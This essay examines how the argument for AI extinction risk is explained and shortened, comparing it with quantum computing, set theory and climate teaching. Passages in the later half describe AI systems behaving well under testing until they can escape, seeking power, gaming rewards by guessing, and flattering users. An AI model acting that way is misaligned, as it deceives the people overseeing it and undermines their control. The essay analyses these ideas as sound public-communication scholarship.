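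Hardwig's advice to suspend judgment works better for a yes-or-no question than for a probability. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%. A layperson who gives the groups equal weight gets about 10%, and one who gives the sceptics ten times as much weight still gets about 2%. The weights are arbitrary, but someone who can't tell which group is right has no good reason to adopt the lower figure and ignore the higher one.

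A layperson can reasonably conclude from expert testimony alone that the risk deserves attention, whether or not such testimony persuades the public or lawmakers. Choosing a policy is harder, because experts who agree that the danger is real disagree about whether developers should stop or continue more carefully. A lawmaker who can't assess the experts' reasons can judge them only by reputation.

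### Choosing a message by its effect

Campaigners who depend on trust also have to be careful about how they choose their messages. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng (2026) deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction, but respects them. Ng objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever turns people against AI. In a British study Ng cites, warnings of extinction largely failed, while warfare and the environment resonated better, and job loss and harm to children moved people to act. Ng considers all of these subjects serious but fears that one-sided campaigns will produce bad laws. Ng compares these campaigns to the way oil companies, in his account, taught people to fear nuclear power, which led to millions of early deaths from air pollution.

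Suppose a campaign has twenty possible claims, ten of them true, and uses the five that test best. If persuasiveness has nothing to do with truth, about half of those five will be false. If the campaign discards the false claims before testing, all five will be true. Testing is therefore harmless if the campaign checks the facts first. The National Academies recommend testing messages before using them. They also accept persuasion as a goal of science communication when the evidence clearly shows that some choices harm the public, as it does for smoking. The evidence on AI and extinction is much less clear, so this defense of persuasion applies to only part of what campaigners want to say.

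A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs can also mislead people, even if every claim is true, because they are hiding their real reason. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they recognize that it might lead only to something like age limits on chatbots. A parent who joined to protect children might be satisfied with age limits, because nobody had given them a reason to want more.

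Ng and Soares disagree about the danger, but both want people to say what actually worries them. A campaigner could do this by starting with jobs or children, then saying that they also fear something worse. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning the worse fear wouldn't make listeners care much less about the nearer harms. But their experiments measured only individual opinions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from those harms.

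## What quantum computing, set theory and climate science show

Good explanations of AI risk are hard to tell from bad ones because experts disagree about what readers should conclude. Quantum computing, set theory and climate science are also hard to explain, but experts in each field agree on the basic results, so anyone can check a short explanation against those results and see what is missing.

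### One qubit and two coin flips

Many popular writers say, wrongly, that a quantum computer is fast because it tries all possible answers at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had been objecting to this explanation for 15 years when he wrote Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* in 2021. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but these writers describe a quantum bit, or qubit, as both at the same time, so a machine with enough qubits would seem to hold every possible answer. Physicists call this state an equal superposition of all the answers. Anyone who looks at it sees only one answer, chosen at random, and could have picked a random answer without a computer.

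The slogan also creates false expectations. A computer that tried everything at once would quickly find the shortest route through a long list of cities, but almost all experts believe a quantum computer won't. They expect enormous speedups on a few problems, such as factoring large numbers, and modest speedups or none on many others.

The slogan leaves out that each possible outcome has an amplitude, a number that can be negative. (Amplitudes can also be complex numbers, but the smallest example doesn't need those.) The chance of seeing an outcome is the square of its amplitude. When a qubit can reach the same outcome in several ways, the amplitudes add up, and a negative one can cancel a positive one. Physicists call this interference.

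The smallest example uses one qubit and an operation named after the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. Applied to a 0, the operation gives an amplitude of 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1. Applied to a 1, it gives 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Start with a 0 and apply the operation once. Each outcome now has a probability of (1/√2)² = 1/2, as with a fair coin. Then apply the operation again without looking at the qubit. It can reach each final outcome by way of 0 or by way of 1, so the amplitudes are

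for 0: (1/√2 × 1/√2) + (1/√2 × 1/√2) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

for 1: (1/√2 × 1/√2) + (1/√2 × −1/√2) = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

The result is 0 every time. Two flips of a fair coin can't guarantee a result like this. The chance of heads then heads is a quarter, and so is the chance of tails then heads, so the second flip comes up heads half the time. It comes up tails the other half, because probabilities are never negative and the two ways of getting tails can't cancel each other.

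Looking at the qubit between the two operations ruins the effect. The observer sees a 0 or a 1, and after the second operation both results are equally likely. Stray contact with the surroundings can ruin the effect in the same way, and preventing it is the main practical difficulty in building quantum computers.

Suppose that between the two operations, the qubit passes through a sealed device containing two hidden bits. The device reverses the sign of the amplitude for 0 if the first bit is 1, and the sign of the amplitude for 1 if the second bit is 1. The final result is then always 0 if the bits are the same and always 1 if they differ. An ordinary computer would have to look up both bits to determine this, but with the qubit, one use of the device is enough. The result doesn't reveal what either bit is, though, whereas someone who believed the slogan would expect to learn both.

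Quantum programmers have to use this arithmetic to make the contributions to each wrong answer cancel and the contributions to the right answer reinforce one another, without knowing in advance which answer is right. Researchers know how to do this only for problems with a suitable mathematical structure.

Even so, the example leaves out most of the subject, including how anyone does this for factoring and what "faster" means. People often ask Aaronson whether a quantum computer will be a million times faster than an ordinary one, or a billion. The answer depends on the size of the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a problem with *n* bits of input takes an ordinary computer 2ⁿ steps and a quantum computer *n*² steps, but that each quantum step takes a million times as long. At 20 bits, the ordinary computer is about 380 times faster. At 30 bits the two are nearly level, and at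 60 the quantum computer is about 320 million times faster. The comparison also assumes that nobody will find a better method for the ordinary computer, though researchers have repeatedly found such methods.

Some of the loss is easy to avoid. "Makes wrong answers cancel out" is as short as "tries all answers at once" and much closer to the truth. A reader still wouldn't know how the cancelling works or why it works only for some problems. Aaronson covers most of this in about 1,400 words with very little arithmetic, and thinks anyone who understands those ideas is ready to read about the latest claimed advance. But he also thinks quantum computing would be hard to explain briefly and honestly without math even if nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

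### A proof that few people can explain

Georg Cantor discovered in the nineteenth century that infinite sets come in different sizes, and that there are more real numbers (the points on a line) than whole numbers. Mathematicians can put the infinite sizes in order, with the smallest called size 0, the next size 1, and so on. The whole numbers have size 0. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that the real numbers have size 1, which would mean that no set is bigger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers.

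Mathematicians normally work from a standard list of axioms about sets, known as ZFC. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that nobody can disprove the continuum hypothesis from these axioms. In 1963 Paul Cohen used a new method called forcing to show that nobody can prove it from them either. Both results assume that the axioms don't contradict one another.

A reader who only wants to know the result can stop there. Explaining how anyone could prove it is much harder. Chow (2007) points out in *A beginner's guide to forcing* that the general strategy is familiar from other parts of mathematics. The axioms of group theory, for instance, apply to operations that people can combine and undo, such as turning a book. One example is enough to show that these axioms don't imply that order is irrelevant. A book tipped forward and then turned to the left ends up in a different position than one turned to the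 left and then tipped forward.

Cohen needed a similar example for sets, a structure in which all the axioms hold and the continuum hypothesis is false. His method, forcing, starts with a structure M that satisfies the axioms and adds a new object U to make a larger one. Cohen built U a piece at a time and kept track of what each piece would force to be true in the larger structure. A badly chosen U might encode information about M that is visible only from outside M, and the larger structure might then break the axioms. U therefore has to be "generic", which roughly means it has no such special features.

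M contains only as many objects as there are whole numbers, yet the axioms imply that some sets are bigger than that. Both can be true because a set counts as bigger *in M* if M contains no way of pairing the set's members with the whole numbers, even if a pairing exists outside M. Chen, in *What's difficult about forcing?*, calls this one of the first great stumbling blocks for learners.

Textbooks contain complete proofs of all this, and a student can check every step, but Chow complains that the student still comes away feeling that only a genius could have found them. By analogy with open research problems, Chow proposes the name "open exposition problem" for a subject that nobody has yet explained so well that it is "totally perspicuous". In such an explanation, every step would have a clear motive, and ideally students would feel that they could have arrived at the results themselves.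 An introduction to AI risk has a much lower standard to meet, since its reader only needs to follow the argument.

Chow admits that the guide doesn't solve the problem. It is an overview that omits most of the proofs, including the long check that the new structure satisfies the axioms and the proof that a set of size ℵ₂ in M still has size ℵ₂ after the addition. Sizes can shrink when the structure grows, and if this one did, the continuum hypothesis might still hold. But Chow tells readers where the gaps are and which textbooks fill them, so they know what they haven't learned.

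Aaronson (2020), in *The Complete Idiot’s Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, made another attempt after a summer of reading textbooks and e-mailing experts. He doubted that any other discovery of equally broad interest was so "sparsely popularized". In his view, the main obstacle is that a reader has to keep four levels of description in mind:

1. A proof is a finite string of symbols.
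2. Gödel's and Cohen's results mean that anyone who had a proof or disproof of the continuum hypothesis could convert it into a proof that the axioms contradict one another.
3. The symbols refer to structures like M, which contain only as many objects as there are whole numbers.
4. From inside such a structure, there are far more.

A statement can be true at one level and false at another, so a reader who loses track of the levels will keep seeing contradictions where there are none.

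Aaronson also admits that from about the age of 16 until a couple of months before he wrote the post, he wrongly assumed that Cohen added a set of in-between size. Cohen actually added more real numbers. Suppose the real numbers start at size 1. Cohen adds enough new ones to bring them up to size 2, and the original real numbers, still of size 1, are now the set in between. Aaronson had thought he could picture all the points on a line, so he took their number as fixed and thought the strange in-between set was what needed adding. He is a theoretical computer scientist who had dreamed of learning this proof since his teens, so a wrong picture can evidently last a long time in a capable and interested person. His post leaves the construction itself for later installments.

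Batzoglou (2022), in *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, goes further and covers all the technically difficult parts. Authors usually define "generic" early and show its purpose later, but Batzoglou explains why the concept is needed before introducing it. People who blame poor exposition hope for this sort of improvement. But Batzoglou warns that the minimum background is "still high", probably a college major in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and recommends some logic too.

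Chen doesn't think forcing is substantially harder than other major theorems in graduate textbooks. But it has many parts, most of them unfamiliar, and Chen finds that a teacher can't easily answer "What is forcing?" during office hours. If Chen is right, forcing is a good example of long inferential distance. Writers have improved the explanation, but it is still far too long for an ordinary magazine article.

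### Four hundred words on the greenhouse effect

Most people have heard of global warming, but hardly anyone can explain how it works. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark surveyed 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego. Only 12% mentioned gases that trap heat, and 3% named the greenhouse effect. None correctly described how greenhouse gases absorb light, and 74% wrongly identified damage to the ozone layer as a major cause.

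The mechanism of global warming is fairly simple. Earth absorbs energy from sunlight, much of it visible, and gives off energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so the energy leaves slowly. When people add more of these gases, it leaves even more slowly, and Earth warms. Ranney and Clark give a 35-word explanation, and report that even some environmental scientists and climate communicators couldn't produce one.

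The researchers wrote a 400-word explanation for their experiments. In one experiment, 126 students at two American universities read it in less than two minutes. Their scores rose from 20% to 56% for explaining the difference between incoming and outgoing energy, from 27% to 63% for what greenhouse gases do to light, and from 19% to 48% for how long energy stays in the atmosphere. The starting scores presumably include partial credit, because no student had mentioned different kinds of light or how long energy stays before reading the text.

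Later experiments also tested people a few days afterwards. One gave people seven surprising statistics instead of an explanation. These are the average scores:

| Participants | What they read | Knowledge, 0–9 (before, just after, days later) | Acceptance of global warming, 1–9 (before, just after, days later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Berkeley students | 400-word explanation | 3.8, 6.5, 6.3 | 6.20, 6.54, 6.44 |
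| 38 online workers | 400-word explanation | 1.9, 4.8, 3.9 | 6.3, 6.6, 6.6 |
| 38 online workers | Seven statistics | Not tested | 6.4, 6.8, not tested |

The gains in knowledge strongly support the view that poor exposition is the main obstacle. Most of these people had presumably seen many news reports about the climate, and they learned more about the mechanism from two minutes with a carefully written text than from all those reports. But the text worked less well outside a leading university. The online workers who returned for the test a few days later scored less than half the available points. High school students who received 45 minutes of instruction over a week started near zero and reached only about 1.1 points out of 4. Five weeks later, those who had also learned six key climate statistics had kept a gain of 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the others.

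Acceptance rose much less than knowledge, partly because it was high to begin with. In the San Diego survey, 80% accepted that global warming was happening, though almost none of them could explain it. They must have relied on something other than knowledge of the mechanism, most likely trust.

Ranney and Clark argued that information can change minds even on a politically divisive subject. In their first group of online workers, conservatives' acceptance rose about as much as other people's (the correlation between conservatism and gain was −0.03). This is encouraging, but the group had only 38 people, too few to rule out a correlation of 0.3 in either direction.

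The seven statistics raised acceptance at least as much as the explanation did, so a rise in acceptance doesn't show that people have understood anything. In another experiment, acceptance fell after people saw accurate but misleading numbers, such as those for the slight cooling between 1940 and 1975.

### The bathtub problem

A reader who knows the mechanism can still draw the wrong conclusion about what to do. Many people assume that the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere will stop rising once emissions stop rising. In a task from *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007), 84% of 212 graduate students at MIT gave answers that violated the conservation of matter. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compared these answers to believing that a bathtub will never overflow even though water runs in faster than it drains.

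In *Knowing how and knowing when* (2019), Sterner, Adawi and colleagues asked 214 people taking an online sustainability course the same kind of question. People emit about 36 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, and forests and oceans take up about 18 billion. If both numbers stayed the same, the atmosphere would gain 18 billion tons every year. To stop the increase, emissions would have to fall by half and then keep falling, because uptake declines when emissions do.

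Participants chose among four graphs of future emissions and uptake, and 21% chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The most popular answer, chosen by about 45%, showed emissions leveling off, like the carbon dioxide graph in the question.

When Sterner and colleagues asked one group of these people directly how emissions and uptake must compare for the amount to stop rising, 54% answered correctly. Another group answered the same question about water in a bathtub, and 70% were right, though only 17% of that group had chosen the right graph. Most people knew the principle of accumulation but hadn't noticed that the graph question called for it. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* argues for a similar conclusion from an experiment with 277 people of varied ages and professions.

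Explaining the bathtub comparison did little good. After 63 people read an explanation, their success rate on the graph question rose from 22% to 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the group that answered the bathtub question without reading an explanation, the rate rose from 17% to 29%. This might mean that people learn more from a question than from an explanation, but that increase could also be chance.

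Some wrong answers came from people who brought in too much knowledge. They wrote about population growth or deforestation and predicted what would probably happen, when the question was what would have to happen.

A longer conversation may help more. Sterner, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *'Out into space?'*, interviewed ten engineering-mathematics students for an average of 70 minutes each. Eight eventually balanced emissions and uptake correctly, some after changing their minds. They were exceptionally well trained in mathematics, so their success can't all be due to the interview. Even so, two of the eight suggested at some point that carbon dioxide breaks down or escapes into space.

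People can support cutting emissions while misjudging how large the cuts need to be. The 2019 study found mistakes about accumulation, but 93% of those who answered a policy question thought society should act strongly now to cut emissions. They had chosen a course on sustainability, so they don't represent the public.

### Processes with nobody in charge

Some misunderstandings are unusually likely to survive good teaching. Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, proposes that this happens when people mistake one type of process for another. Chi calls the circulation of blood a direct process. The spread of dye through water is an emergent process. It looks similar to circulation because the color seems to flow from one place to another, but no molecule pushes the others along or is directed toward clear water.

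Some made-up numbers show how the pattern arises. Suppose the left half of a tank has 100 dye molecules and the right half has 20, and each molecule has a one in ten chance of crossing to the other half each minute. In the first minute, on average, ten cross to the right and two to the left, so the right half gains eight. Once each half has 60, about six cross in each direction every minute, so the color stops changing even though the molecules keep moving.

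Natural selection also has nobody in charge. In the standard account, giraffes evolved long necks because those with slightly longer necks had more surviving offspring, and no giraffe was trying to change the species. A student may instead say that giraffes grew long necks to reach high leaves. *Student Learning of Emergent Science Processes Using the PAIR-C Framework* (2020) reports that students commonly think agents produce such patterns on purpose, and that ordinary teaching often fails to change this. According to *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures*, students think about these processes as if they were sequences of events, when they need to think about the whole collection at once.

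If this is right, correcting one fact at a time won't help much, because the student will fit each new fact into the wrong kind of explanation. Chi suggests teaching the general structure of emergent processes instead, so that students can recognize it in heat, electricity and evolution. This is a hypothesis, and Chi concedes that a precise definition of the two types is probably impossible.

### Three kinds of resistance

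These cases resist explanation for different reasons, and parts of the argument for AI risk resemble each of them.

| Source of difficulty | Clearest example | Similar part of the argument for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Many prerequisites | Forcing | Whether developers could detect and correct bad goals in time |
| A wrong default picture | "Tries all answers at once"; dye that seems to head for clear water | How a system comes to have a goal that nobody gave it |
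| A conclusion that depends on quantities | Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere | How strongly an AI would seek power; whether safety work keeps up |

The four steps of the basic argument for AI risk have far fewer prerequisites than forcing, and nobody needs a college major to follow them. But a listener, like Aaronson's reader, has to keep several levels apart. What developers want may differ from what they reward, which may differ from what the system ends up aiming at, and the system's behavior during a test may not reveal either difference. Someone who assumes that all four match won't see a problem.

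Misconceptions are probably a bigger obstacle for lay audiences. One is that a program does only what its programmers wrote, and another is that a machine would have to become conscious and hate people to be dangerous. Both assume that someone is in control, either the programmer or the machine. Training is closer to Chi's emergent processes, because a system's tendencies come from a huge number of small adjustments, none of them made to give it a particular goal.

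The comparison applies to the training, though, not to the system it produces. A teacher explaining how dye spreads only has to persuade the student that nobody is steering it. Someone explaining AI risk also has to show that a process in which nobody chooses the goal can produce a system that pursues one. Natural selection, for example, has no aims but produced animals that have them.

A small calculation can correct a reader's wrong picture, as it does for qubits. If the chatbot that learned to guess during training faces 1,000 questions it can't answer, and one guess in five earns a point, it gets 200 points by guessing and none by admitting it doesn't know. No programmer told it to guess, and it didn't have to want to deceive anybody. The example leaves out extinction, but it corrects the picture in a few sentences.

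Some conclusions depend on amounts, which a picture of how something works doesn't supply. The greenhouse mechanism explains why more carbon dioxide warms the planet, but a skeptic can accept it and still think the warming will be small. Similarly, a listener can accept that power helps with most goals and still reasonably ask how strongly an AI would pursue it.

People may make the bathtub mistake about AI too. Suppose that new AI systems introduce 15 serious faults a month and researchers fix 10. The number of unfixed faults then grows by five a month. If researchers start fixing 12 a month, it still grows by three. Someone who hears only that safety research is expanding may conclude that the danger is shrinking, just as people conclude that atmospheric carbon dioxide will level off once emissions do. These numbers are invented, because nobody has such a count for AI. Faults also differ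 from tons of carbon dioxide in that one fault might matter more than all the rest.

### What changes when the answer is unknown

Ranney and Clark could grade their students because scientists know how the greenhouse effect works, and Sterner and colleagues could mark one graph as correct. A researcher can likewise grade a reader's account of the argument for AI risk, but not the reader's final opinion. When acceptance of global warming rises, people have moved closer to the truth, whereas a rise in worry about AI might be an improvement or a mistake. The experiments with statistics also show that acceptance can rise or fall even when people are given no explanation.

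An explanation can also be shorter when experts agree. A teacher who has shown that amplitudes cancel in a quantum computer doesn't need to present an opposing view, but an honest explanation of AI risk has to include the main objections to its unsettled premises. Those objections add length however well the explanation is written.

By Chow's definition, an open exposition problem must concern a known result. Parts of the argument for AI risk qualify, including how rewards shape a system and why staying in operation helps with most goals. Whether an advanced AI would go as far as seizing control is an open research problem. A writer can point out that gap, as Chow points out the proofs he omits, but no textbook fills it.

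## What is lost when the argument for AI risk is shortened

People have written the argument for AI risk at almost every length. The shortest well-known version is the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement from 2023, which ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Simon Skade posted a 230-word pitch on LessWrong for smart people who are new to the subject. Zhang's article, *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, has about 2,500 words, and *Deadly by Default* has about 8,000. Its author, Duncan Sabien, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The longest version is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a supplementary website. Soares gave the book's length as about 60,000 words in his announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025).

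At 240 words a minute, these take about six seconds, one minute, ten minutes, half an hour and just over four hours to read.

| Version | Words | Conclusion | Mechanism | Why misalignment is hard to prevent | Probability | Answers to objections | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement | 22 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only that the risk should be a priority |
| Skade's pitch | 230 | Yes | Yes | Briefly | No | No | No |
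| Zhang's article | 2,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A few | Several options, briefly |
| Sabien's primer | 8,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No figure | One in each of ten sections | Government action, no details |
| The book and its website | 60,000 and more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near certainty | Many | An enforced international ban |

These versions have different authors, so length doesn't explain every difference between them. But the mechanism can clearly be explained briefly. In the pitch, Skade argues that an AI able to design a smarter AI could start a rapid chain of improvements. Developers can select systems that seem friendly, but they understand too little of what happens inside them to be confident of the result. Human values are a tiny part of all possible values, and a superintelligence with other values would use the Earth's atoms for its own purposes.

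Newcomers may not understand this, however. One reader couldn't follow the sentence about selecting friendly systems, and Skade then needed more than 150 words to explain that unfriendly systems might also behave well until they could escape. Skade added that an even fuller introduction would explain why an AI capable of very difficult new tasks would pursue goals at all, but left that part out because it had proved hard to explain. Grace found the same gap in the second step of the argument.

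The probability column has the fewest entries, though a figure takes only a word or two. News reports can be just as vague. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, which could mean one in a billion or 99%. *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* deliberately omits many of the signs of uncertainty found in Zhang's usual writing. Zhang explained in a comment on the article that readers would probably enjoy it more without them. Leaving out one "perhaps" matters little, but a reader who sees none may overestimate the author's certainty.

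Leaving out part of the argument can lead readers to believe something false, as well as depriving them of something they need. A commenter on Skade's pitch offered a "shorter" version, about 50 words long, in which companies will probably program the first superintelligent AIs to make most people suffer, because greedy companies accept that as a side effect. This version keeps the alarming conclusion but changes the reason for it, since the developers in Skade's pitch fail to give the AI the values they want, while the commenter's succeed.

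### Two sentences on fast takeoff

Even a long text can omit something important. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Collier complains that it spends only two sentences on fast takeoff, a sudden jump to superhuman ability. Collier also worries about superintelligence, but thinks the book's most drastic claims depend on fast takeoff.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one real attempt to align a superintelligence, and that people almost never solve a hard technical problem without learning from mistakes. Collier replies that if AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from each generation of weaker systems, so they get more than one attempt. Whether there is only one attempt also affects policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while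 companies train leading systems on tens of thousands. This limit makes more sense if the next system might suddenly be unstoppable than if developers will have years of warning.

Yudkowsky said in response to an earlier version of Collier's review that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, but doesn't report Yudkowsky's reasons. One possible reason comes from a commenter on *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, who argues that however slowly AI improves, there will eventually be a first system that could reliably defeat all of humanity, and the methods for aligning it will have to work the first time.

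A calculation with invented numbers shows how both could be partly right. Suppose that developers with no relevant experience would have a 95% chance of failing at that decisive attempt. Ten generations of weaker AI come first, and each teaches them enough to remove a quarter of the remaining risk. The chance of failure is then

0.95 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If each generation removes only 2% of the remaining risk, it is

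0.95 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

Yudkowsky's claim that there is only one decisive attempt doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. But failure stays nearly certain only if developers learn very little from weaker systems that applies to the stronger one. That could happen because a fast takeoff leaves no time for ten generations of systems, or because superintelligence is too different from anything before it. According to Collier, the book also relies on the second claim but mostly leaves it implicit.

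Other reviewers noticed the same gap. In the fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a new technique lets one AI become much smarter by running on more chips at once. Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, thinks that if they consider such a jump likely, it is their main disagreement with everyone else, and they should have spent more time justifying it.

Some of this loss was avoidable. Transformer's *Book Review* points out that the book spends five pages on how nuclear reactors work and why Chernobyl exploded. One of those pages would have been enough to explain why AI might improve suddenly, or why the argument holds even if it doesn't.

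### Shapes that pass the same test

The comments under the book's announcement on LessWrong include a dispute about distortion. Zack Davis asked how MIRI answers the objection that AI training is more like animal breeding than natural selection, because breeders choose what to select for and so can steer the result. Sabien, answering personally and not for MIRI, replied that selection can have side effects nobody is watching for. For example, a tiger's coat evolved to fool prey that can't easily tell orange from green, but it looks bright orange to a human. Sabien then quoted the explanation of misalignment from *Deadly by Default*.

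In one picture, colored lines represent the tests that developers give an AI, and a black shape that fits the lines represents the AI they want. Next to it are several other black shapes that fit the lines equally well but bulge in different directions where there are no lines. The AI that comes out of training could be any of these, so it will probably do something unexpected in situations the tests didn't cover.

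Davis called this a wrong explanation of a real difficulty. Training doesn't choose at random among the systems that pass, and there is evidence that it strongly favors simple ones. The number of strange shapes that would also fit is therefore a poor guide to which one developers will get. Developers should worry instead that they don't know which lines to draw.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a program has to learn a rule from three examples, in which 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, and 3 gives 6. Doubling fits, but so does

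2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the second part is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3. When x is 4, the formula gives 8 + 6c, which could be anything. If training picked c at random, nobody could predict the program's answer for 4. But a program that prefers simple rules will always choose doubling and answer 8. That is a mistake if the programmer wanted the answers to stop rising at 6, since the three examples didn't show this.

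The program can fail either way, but different precautions would catch the failure. If training picks rules at random, the programmer can train two programs and compare them, and they will almost certainly give different answers for 4. If training favors simple rules, both will answer 8, and their agreement will falsely reassure the programmer. Someone who learned about misalignment from the picture might therefore trust a safety check that doesn't work.

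Davis took the danger seriously, described the situation as terrifying, and had given copies of the book to two mathematics professors and $1,000 to MIRI. The complaint was partly about persuasion. Policymakers see every day that AI systems do roughly what their makers intended, so they may not believe an explanation that makes this seem almost impossible. Davis also objected to weak arguments for true conclusions, and wrote in another discussion that a prosecutor shouldn't get away with a weak case just because the defendant is guilty.

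Sabien, who endorses the book's position, defended the picture. Sabien accepted that training favors simple systems and called this a reason for slightly more hope, but didn't think the effect was strong enough to remove the problem. Sabien also agreed that nobody knows which lines to draw, but thought that even perfect lines would not be enough, and planned to separate these two points more clearly in future writing.

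One of Sabien's colleagues at MIRI argued that the picture skips a step but starts and ends in the same place as the full argument. Developers choose training data, the data don't fully specify what the developers want, and the AI turns out differently. The simplest system that fits might also look bizarre to people who can't see all the patterns in the data. Davis answered with an invalid syllogism: all squares are quadrilaterals, all rectangles are quadrilaterals, therefore all squares are rectangles. All three statements are true, but the third doesn't follow from the first two.

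The picture is accurate, because many different systems can pass the same tests. The surrounding text distorts the argument by saying that "the only constraint on the AI's shape is the tests". If training also favors simplicity, that is a second constraint. A more accurate explanation would be hardly any longer: training tends to find a simple system that passes the tests, but nobody knows how to choose the tests so that this system is the one they want.

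The primer ends with a warning that it doesn't give the full argument for any of its ten points, and that readers shouldn't reject a claim over a flaw in a brief summary. This is a fair way to deal with omissions, but it doesn't help much with distortions, because a reader who doesn't notice a distortion has no reason to look for a better explanation.

### "Grown, not built"

Some phrases are true but leave out what a reader needs to draw a conclusion. The best example is that modern AI is grown, not built, or "grown, not crafted," as the book puts it. The phrase corrects the common belief that programmers write down what an AI will do. Zhang's article adds that developers shape an AI after growing it. First they give a network several thousand libraries' worth of information, from which it learns to predict the next word extremely well. Then they train it to act as a helpful assistant in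 many situations.

In the book, the phrase supports the claim that AI will have strange values, because nobody can type in the right ones. But people also grow things that turn out as expected, as farmers did with wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. Sabien pointed out, however, that breeders who wanted pugs and bulldogs got dogs with breathing problems. "Grown" describes both cases equally well, so the word alone doesn't show whether something will turn out as expected.

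Collier thinks the phrase may even count against the book. Today's AI systems are trained on human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, and their faults so far have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps them using the product. Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, became notorious for a jealous outburst at a journalist whose marriage it had tried to break up, but jealousy is a familiar human emotion. Developers have since made such behavior very rare. Collier agrees that their methods may not work on much more capable systems, but thinks a book that uses Sydney as evidence should mention them.

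Collier also notes that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected people to craft AI by hand, so the fact that developers grow it can't be the only reason for it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that there are two reasons, one that applies to any superintelligence and one that applies to current methods. That would be consistent, but a reader who knows only the phrase hasn't heard the first reason.

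The phrase would be much more informative with a few more words, as in "grown from human writing, then trained with rewards." Davis thought that training on human writing was arguably good for safety, and that the danger would increase as developers relied more on rewards, which they can get wrong. A reader of the longer phrase at least knows there are two stages and can ask which matters more.

### What newcomers could not find

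*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by a reviewer with a background in social science and national security who hadn't thought much about AI risk. Before reading the book, the reviewer considered extinction by AI about as far-fetched as an asteroid strike, but afterwards was unsure and listed three things the book hadn't explained.

The first was why an AI would want to survive. The reviewer asked why an AI with unpredictable desires from training couldn't be as indifferent to its own survival as to ours. The reviewer couldn't find any argument about this, though the book's online supplement gives one with its coffee robot example, and commenters quickly gave others, such as that nobody can enjoy a movie while dead. So the reviewer had read the whole book without learning a central idea that takes a few sentences to explain.

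But the reviewer also asked what exactly would survive, which the coffee robot example doesn't settle. Many separate copies of an AI can run on the same weights, the numbers it learns in training. The book's scenario assumes that the copies cooperate to preserve their shared weights, but identical twins share their DNA and don't automatically cooperate.

The second was why an AI's desires would have no limit. The book argues that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never completely satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. The reviewer thought that having many preferences could restrain it. The reviewer would happily kill the mosquitoes in the back yard, but doesn't spray because that would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. A commenter replied that the mosquitoes are alive only because they aren't enough of a nuisance, which would be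 a precarious position for humanity. Neither argument shows how an AI would weigh such tradeoffs, and this part of the case was unfinished before anyone shortened it.

The third was why there would be no stage in between, when an AI might defeat humanity but might also lose. This is the gap Collier found. The reviewer could only guess at the book's reasons.

Analogies caused trouble as well. The book compares training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, yet people now drink diet soda. The reviewer objected that evolution favors reproduction and obesity harms it, so artificial sweetener could bring people closer to evolution's supposed goal. The reviewer knew this wasn't the intended lesson, but complained that analogies "don't tell me where to stop". The actor and writer Stephen Fry, by contrast, says in an endorsement on the publisher's page for *If Anyone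 Builds It, Everyone Dies* that its analogies and parables make the subject clearer than any other book has. An analogy can easily make one reader feel informed and mislead another. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, complains more generally that the book has so many parables that its premises are hard to identify.

Transformer noted that the book also doesn't explain why humans keep monkeys around if a smarter species gets rid of anything that isn't useful to it. A commenter replied that 233 pages can't cover everything, that the website answers the same question about horses, and that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. This is a good answer, but it doesn't help readers who don't know it exists.

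### Would the reader choose the same policy?

One measure of how much these losses matter is whether readers of a short version would want the same policy as readers of a long one.

The 22-word Statement on AI Risk does not commit its signers to any particular policy. It is consistent with funding safety research, regulating companies or banning superintelligence. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it and went on building more capable systems.

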